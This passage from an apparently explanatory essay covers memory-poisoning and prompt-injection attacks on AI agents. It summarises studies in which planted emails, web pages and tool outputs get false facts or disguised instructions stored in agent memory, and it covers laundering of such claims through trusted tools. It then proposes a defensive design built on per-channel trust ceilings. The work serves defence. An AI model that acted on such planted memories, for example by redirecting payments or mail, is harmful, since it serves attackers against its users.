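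Christiano also proves that in the worst case, any protocol must lose about ρ√*k* per dishonest user just to gather enough evidence to identify them. Ignoring constant factors, the upper bound for 1,000 interactions is 100ρ and the lower bound is 32ρ. Agents that pooled their verified outcomes could spread this loss, but the protocol assumes verifiable identities, which email addresses and web pages usually don't provide.

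## Which part of channel trust can be learned, and which must designers set?

A reputation system needs verifiable identities because a track record describes whoever made the earlier claims, and someone else may make the next one. Suppose 98 of the secretary's 100 calendar entries have proved correct. An attacker who steals the secretary's password inherits that record, and the agent takes the attacker's first false entry to be the secretary's 101st entry.

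Two probabilities are involved. Let *r* be the probability that a claim is true if its usual source made it, and let *c* be the probability that someone else made it. If an intruder's claims are always false, the probability that the claim is true is

(1 − *c*) · *r*.

With *r* = 0.98 and *c* = 0.05, this is 0.93. The result can't exceed 1 − *c*, or 0.95, however good the secretary's record becomes.

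The agent can learn *r* by counting verified claims, but it can't learn *c* that way. A run of 100 entries without a forgery would suggest a forgery rate below about 3% if the rate were constant, but attackers may wait for an entry that is worth forging. A record from before a password leaked also contains no information about forgeries after the leak. Estimating *c* requires knowing who can write to the channel, how the channel checks their identity, and what a successful forgery would be worth. The people who deploy the agent can find this out, but it isn't in the table of claims.

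### What developers already set

AI companies already publish rules that treat text differently depending on its source. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which each instruction's authority depends on its source, such as OpenAI, a developer or a user. Other text has no authority by default. The first version of the Model Spec, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, treated instructions inside tool outputs, files and quoted text as information. The February 2025 version, summarised in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, ranked untrusted data last, to be ignored by default.

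OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how memories, conversations and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The rules describe how models should behave, but OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect" them, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*.

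Anthropic makes the same distinction. Its model Claude takes instructions from three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and users (*Claude's new constitution*). Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should treat instructions in other material, such as an email that a user shares, as information to consider, not as orders. Claude should also match its trust in a channel to the channel's security. A channel that only Claude can write to is usually more secure than one that others can write to.

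These rules mainly determine which channels have the authority to instruct an agent, not how reliable those channels are, so they don't stop false information. An email falsely stating that a supplier has a new bank account contains no instruction, so an agent could follow every rule about authority and still pay the wrong account.

### How false content gets into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which agents write to long-term memory:

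- Text that the agent reads explicitly tells it to remember something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems relevant.
- The agent summarises a session because it is ending or has become too long.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

Dash and colleagues call these write channels, although each is a way of storing content rather than a route by which it arrives. Only the first needs a command that a filter could recognise. In the other three, the model decides what to keep, so a false statement can get in by looking useful. Summaries also often lose track of where a statement came from, and models tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance when summarising, so an attacker can get a claim stored by repeating it.

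Dash and colleagues tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. Attackers could only place text in material the agents read during ordinary work. OpenClaw stored the malicious content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Stored content affected behaviour in a later session 17% of the time for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes. Hermes saves more readily and loads its memory automatically at the start of each session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. The difference in storage rates was largest for plausible false facts with no command attached, which OpenClaw stored 8% of the time and Hermes 65%.

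Filters built to catch hidden commands give only partial protection. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested detected 84% of attacks that contained explicit signs of manipulation, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary content.

Attackers can easily use email to plant false memories in an agent, because anyone can send it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested five agent designs with four models and found that about 98% of the malicious content sent by email reached the agents' memories. About 60% of the attacks later changed what the agent did. In one example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. Combining a stricter policy on what to save with a check on entries at retrieval sharply reduced the attacks' success rate, with little loss of usefulness.

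#### Does the channel make a difference?

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared channels directly by running ten models on 1,227 cases in which false content entered memory and could affect a later task. The agent gave the answer the attacker wanted in 60.6% of cases when the content came from user messages, 63.8% when it came from tool outputs, and 63.9% when it came from other agents.

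False content succeeded more often through tool outputs and other agents than through user messages, but only by about three percentage points. For one model, GLM-4-32B, the order was reversed. The channels also had different numbers and mixes of cases, which could account for some of the gap. Because the success rates are so similar, they are a poor basis for deciding how far to trust each channel. The channels differ much more in how easily an attacker can write to them. An outsider can publish a web page for a search tool to find, but has to break into an account to send a message as the manager.

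Gao and colleagues also tested a defence with fixed trust weights for each channel. Their system normally gave the model the three memory entries most relevant to a question. Before this selection, the defence multiplied each entry's relevance score by 0.7 if it came from a user, 0.4 if it came from a tool and 0.3 if it came from another agent. Trusted background entries kept their full score. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

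| Type of attack | No defence | Channel weights |
|---|---|---|
| One false entry | 45.4% | 43.7% |
| Several entries, harmless separately | 51.7% | 17.0% |
| An entry that takes effect only in a certain situation | 76.7% | 71.8% |
| All cases | 62.6% | 52.4% |

The weights affect only which entries the model reads. They worked well against attacks that need several entries, probably because pushing one entry out of the top three is enough to break the attack. A single false entry that closely matches the question can still make the top three, and the model then treats it like any other entry. Channel trust can limit the damage only if it also affects how much the agent believes a claim after retrieving it.

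Combining the weights with two checks on new entries lowered the overall attack success rate to 10.7%. However, one of these checks rejects entries that would overwrite trusted information, so it can also block legitimate corrections. The agents still got 94% of ordinary tasks right, but those tasks involved no later corrections, so this figure doesn't measure how many the defence would block. A control that rejected every new entry cut successful attacks to 3.7%, but the agents then answered only 2.2% of questions correctly when the answer depended on a legitimate update.

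### Why the text can't vouch for itself

An alternative to trusting channels is to have a model score each new entry and store only those above a threshold. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes such a defence for an agent that answers questions about medical records. Attackers tried to make the agent treat one patient's ID number as another's. The defence gave each entry a trust score from 0 to 1, based on checks such as whether the generated code was safe and relevant to the question, and whether the text contained known attack phrases.

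The results depended almost entirely on the model doing the scoring. GPT-4o-mini gave all 23 candidate entries scores of 0.4 or less, so the defence rejected every one, which kept out attacks but left the memory empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a perfect 1.0 to 82 of the 151 entries it scored, and 54 of those 82 were attacks.

Adjusting the threshold would not have helped Gemini. Its scores were all either 1.0 or at most 0.4, so any threshold between those values stores the same 82 entries. Of these, 54 were attacks and 28 were legitimate, and no threshold can separate them because they all scored 1.0. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the defence worked as a "confidence filter" rather than a security filter, and suggest checking entries against an independent database.

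In Singh's test, the model that estimated reliability from wording gave hesitantly worded false claims an average score of 0.25. When Singh reworded them to sound authoritative, with phrases such as "confirmed" and "verified", the average rose to 0.96. Singh wrote both the claims and the scoring rules, so the test shows that confident wording can be forged but doesn't measure how often real attackers would succeed. Still, wording can't be the basis for trust, because anyone who controls the text controls its wording.

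### Capping reliability by channel

Singh's remedy is to give each channel a ceiling. The reliability of a claim is then

*r* = min(channel ceiling, reliability suggested by the wording).

Hesitant wording can still lower a claim's reliability, but confident wording can't raise it above the ceiling.

To test this, Singh simulated a memory in which four trusted claims had established a fact. An attacker then added between 1 and 50 false claims through a channel with a ceiling of 0.2. Each figure in the table shows how often the false value won in 400 trials.

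| Memory rule | 1 false claim | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the most frequent value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust the wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cap reliability by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the attacker's channel the same trust as the others, the attack again succeeded every time, so the protection came from the ceiling, not the probabilistic update. Singh assigned the channels' trust levels by hand, so the simulation shows what correct ceilings can achieve but doesn't test whether an agent could learn them.

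#### Why repetition stops working

The cap works because a claim with reliability 0.5 has zero weight in a weighted vote between two values, so 50 copies of it also add nothing.

Just above 0.5, each claim adds a little, and repetition can overcome any fixed amount of opposing evidence. If each of the four trusted claims has reliability 0.9, together they give odds of 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1. The number of false claims needed to overturn them depends on the ceiling:

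| Ceiling on the attacker's channel | False claims needed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | No number is enough |
| 0.51 | 220 |
| 0.55 | 44 |
| 0.60 | 22 |
| 0.70 | 11 |
| 0.80 | 7 |

Singh reports that the defence holds up to a ceiling of 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. The 0.55 figure probably reflects the size of the test, which allowed at most 50 false claims. An attacker needs 44 false claims to succeed at a ceiling of 0.55 and 55 at 0.54. With enough false claims, an attack would succeed at any ceiling above 0.5.

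The safe ceiling is lower when there are more candidate values. With *K* candidates and all wrong values equally likely, as Singh assumes, a claim multiplies the odds of its value against each rival by

*r*(*K* − 1) / (1 − *r*),

which equals 1 when *r* is 1/*K*. If the meeting could be on any of three days, a claim with reliability 0.5 doubles the odds, and 17 of them would overturn the four trusted claims. An attacker could even raise *K*, because Singh's memory adds every new value it encounters to the list of candidates.

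A ceiling that is too low creates the opposite problem. With two candidates, a claim of reliability 0.2 divides the odds of its value by four, so it counts as evidence for the other value. An attacker who knew this could make the agent reject the true value by repeating it seven times through the distrusted channel. Singh's simulated attackers asserted only the false value, so the test didn't cover this case. The simplest way to avoid both problems is to give claims from an insecure channel zero weight, however many candidates there are.

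#### Laundering

The ceiling fails if the agent bases it on the wrong channel. In Singh's simulation, the attacker passed the same false claims through a trusted tool that had taken in the attacker's data. The claims received the tool's high ceiling, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. When the claims received the low ceiling of their original source instead, the success rate fell back to 0%.

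Singh found the same pattern in a small coding assistant. A false web page about a change of database fooled a memory that only stored and retrieved text, but not the capped memory. When the same claim came through a trusted tool, it fooled the capped memory too, unless it was still labeled with its origin. In both tests the correct labels were available. Singh describes how a system would have to track origins but leaves building one to future work.

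Laundering can happen through ordinary calendar programs, many of which automatically add invitations that arrive by email. If the assistant gives everything in the calendar the secretary's ceiling, a stranger can plant a false meeting date by sending an invitation. The invitation should keep the ceiling for email from strangers. More generally, if the agent derives a note from several claims and needs all of them, the note's ceiling should be the lowest of theirs.

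This is hard to do when a model writes the note. Dash and colleagues point out that models can't reliably tell which source a statement came from once several sources are in the same context. A program outside the model should therefore label text as it arrives. If the model then summarises a contract, an email and a web page together, any of them could have influenced any sentence, so the program has to give the whole summary the web page's ceiling, the lowest of the three. After a few such steps, most of the memory could have the lowest ceiling. Having the model extract claims from each source separately would limit this, because each claim would depend on only one source. Only a check through a more secure channel should raise a claim's ceiling.

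#### The cost to legitimate corrections

A low ceiling blocks true claims as effectively as false ones. Singh tested this by sending correct information through a channel with a ceiling of 0.3. Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 100% without the ceiling. With the ceiling, accuracy was 88% in scenarios with few conflicts and 21% in those with a lot of contradictory noise.

Part of this loss may occur because the low ceiling makes a claim count against the value it supports. A weight of zero would remove that effect, but the correction still couldn't win. The influence limiter lets a useful source earn more influence over time, whereas a fixed ceiling deliberately never rises, since an attacker can also earn a good record. But with a fixed ceiling, the agent needs some other way to tell a true correction from an attack through the same insecure channel.

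### A combined design

The evidence suggests a five-step design in which designers set the limits and the agent learns within them. Researchers have tested some of the parts separately, but none of the experiments above tested them together.

To see how the steps interact, suppose the manager asks the assistant to pay the supplier's €20,000 invoice. This week, the secretary copied the supplier's account number, account A, from the signed contract into the company's records. The colleague has sent three emails this week giving a different number, account B, which a public web page also lists. Assume that one of the two numbers is correct and that both were equally likely beforehand.

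#### Step 1: designers set a ceiling for each channel

The ceiling should depend on who could write to the channel without being noticed. The figures here are only illustrative:

| Channel | Who could write to it | Ceiling for payments |
|---|---|---|
| Company records | The secretary, or someone with a stolen password and phone | 0.95 |
| Email from the colleague's verified account | The colleague, or someone who has taken over the account | 0.90 |
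| Email from strangers | Anyone | Zero weight |
| Public web pages | The page's owner or anyone who can edit it | Zero weight |

Ceilings can vary with the stakes. Few people would bother to forge a museum's opening hours, so a web page could have a high ceiling for those and a ceiling of zero for claims about bank accounts. The agent can also keep a claim that has zero weight. If a stranger's email is the only evidence on some point, the agent can report what the email contains and where it came from.

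Singh's simulation supports ceilings, and the test by Gao and colleagues gives weaker support to fixed channel weights. The proposal to choose these figures from facts about passwords and permissions is an inference, and no experiment here shows that designers can do so accurately.

#### Step 2: the agent learns reliability below the ceiling

The agent keeps a record of verified claims for each source, separated by kind of item where there is enough data. It then uses the lower of the source's learned reliability and its ceiling. If the secretary's learned reliability is 0.97, the agent uses the ceiling of 0.95, but if the colleague's is 0.85, it uses 0.85. Even if the web page has been right 200 times, the agent gives it no weight on payments.

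The formula (1 − *c*) · *r* would be more exact and would give 0.92 for the secretary, but the minimum is simpler. Singh tested the minimum, although with reliability estimated from wording instead of a track record. Experiments such as those with BaRe-Mem showed that agents can learn useful reliabilities from verified outcomes, but they did not use ceilings. Combining learned reliabilities with a ceiling is therefore an inference from separate results.

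The ceiling mainly limits what a patient attacker can gain from a long run of true claims, but a source can still earn trust up to the ceiling and then lie.

#### Step 3: linked sources share one vote

The secretary's entry gives odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19 for account A. Each of the colleague's emails gives odds of 0.85/0.15 = 5.67 for account B. If the agent counted the three emails as independent, they would give combined odds of 5.67³ = 182, and account B would have a probability of 0.91.

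But anyone who had taken over the colleague's email account could have sent all three, and a colleague who had misread the number would have repeated the mistake. The emails should therefore count as one vote. The odds are then 19 to 5.67 in favor of account A, a probability of 0.77.

This rule also stops large numbers of false claims from outvoting trusted ones, which a ceiling above 0.5 would otherwise allow. Seven false claims at 0.80 could overturn four independent trusted claims, but if the seven share a vote, they count as one. The agent should group claims that a single break-in or mistake could make false together, such as those from one account, one website owner or one original document. It should base the groups on provenance where possible, because an attacker can manipulate groups based on agreement.

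Berti-Equille tested a related rule on agents that shared a base model, with mixed results. Applying it to email accounts and websites is inference.

#### Step 4: high-stakes conflicts trigger a check

A probability of 0.77 might be enough to choose a restaurant, but not to send €20,000. If the assistant paid account A, it would have a 23% chance of paying the wrong account. If money sent to the wrong account could not be recovered, the expected loss would be €4,600, far more than the cost of a phone call.

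The check must use a channel that is independent of the disputed claims. The assistant could ask the manager to call the supplier on a number the company had before the dispute. Replying to one of the colleague's emails, or calling a number given in it, would be useless if an attacker controlled the account.

Checks also recover some of the corrections that ceilings block. If the web page alone had listed account B, its zero weight would have left the agent's belief unchanged, but the agent could still have asked the manager about the conflict. An attacker could exploit this to flood the manager with false alarms, so the agent should combine all the claims about one item into a single question. It should also check some high-stakes claims that nothing contradicts, such as the first account number it receives for a new supplier.

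The models in Chu and Huang's test often bought useless checks, so I infer that a program should compare the cost of a check with the expected loss.

#### Step 5: reliability never confers authority

Suppose the colleague has been right about 200 meeting dates and then writes, "Send me a copy of every invoice from now on." The record makes the colleague's dates more believable, but it doesn't entitle them to the invoices.

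An agent's memory can blur this distinction, because an instruction can be worded as a fact. Dash and colleagues give the example of a web page stating that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication. An agent that stores this as a preference will act on it in later sessions, although the user never expressed it. This problem makes up much of the MemPoison benchmark, where 661 of the 1,227 cases targeted preferences and another 132 targeted instructions.

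The agent should therefore store instructions and preferences separately from other facts, and accept them only through channels that belong to someone with the authority to give them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules also separate information from instructions, but applying that separation to every stored preference is an inference from those rules. Models don't always follow such rules, so it would be safer for a program to enforce the separation when the agent writes to memory. If a web page describes what the manager wants, the assistant can ask the manager and store the answer.
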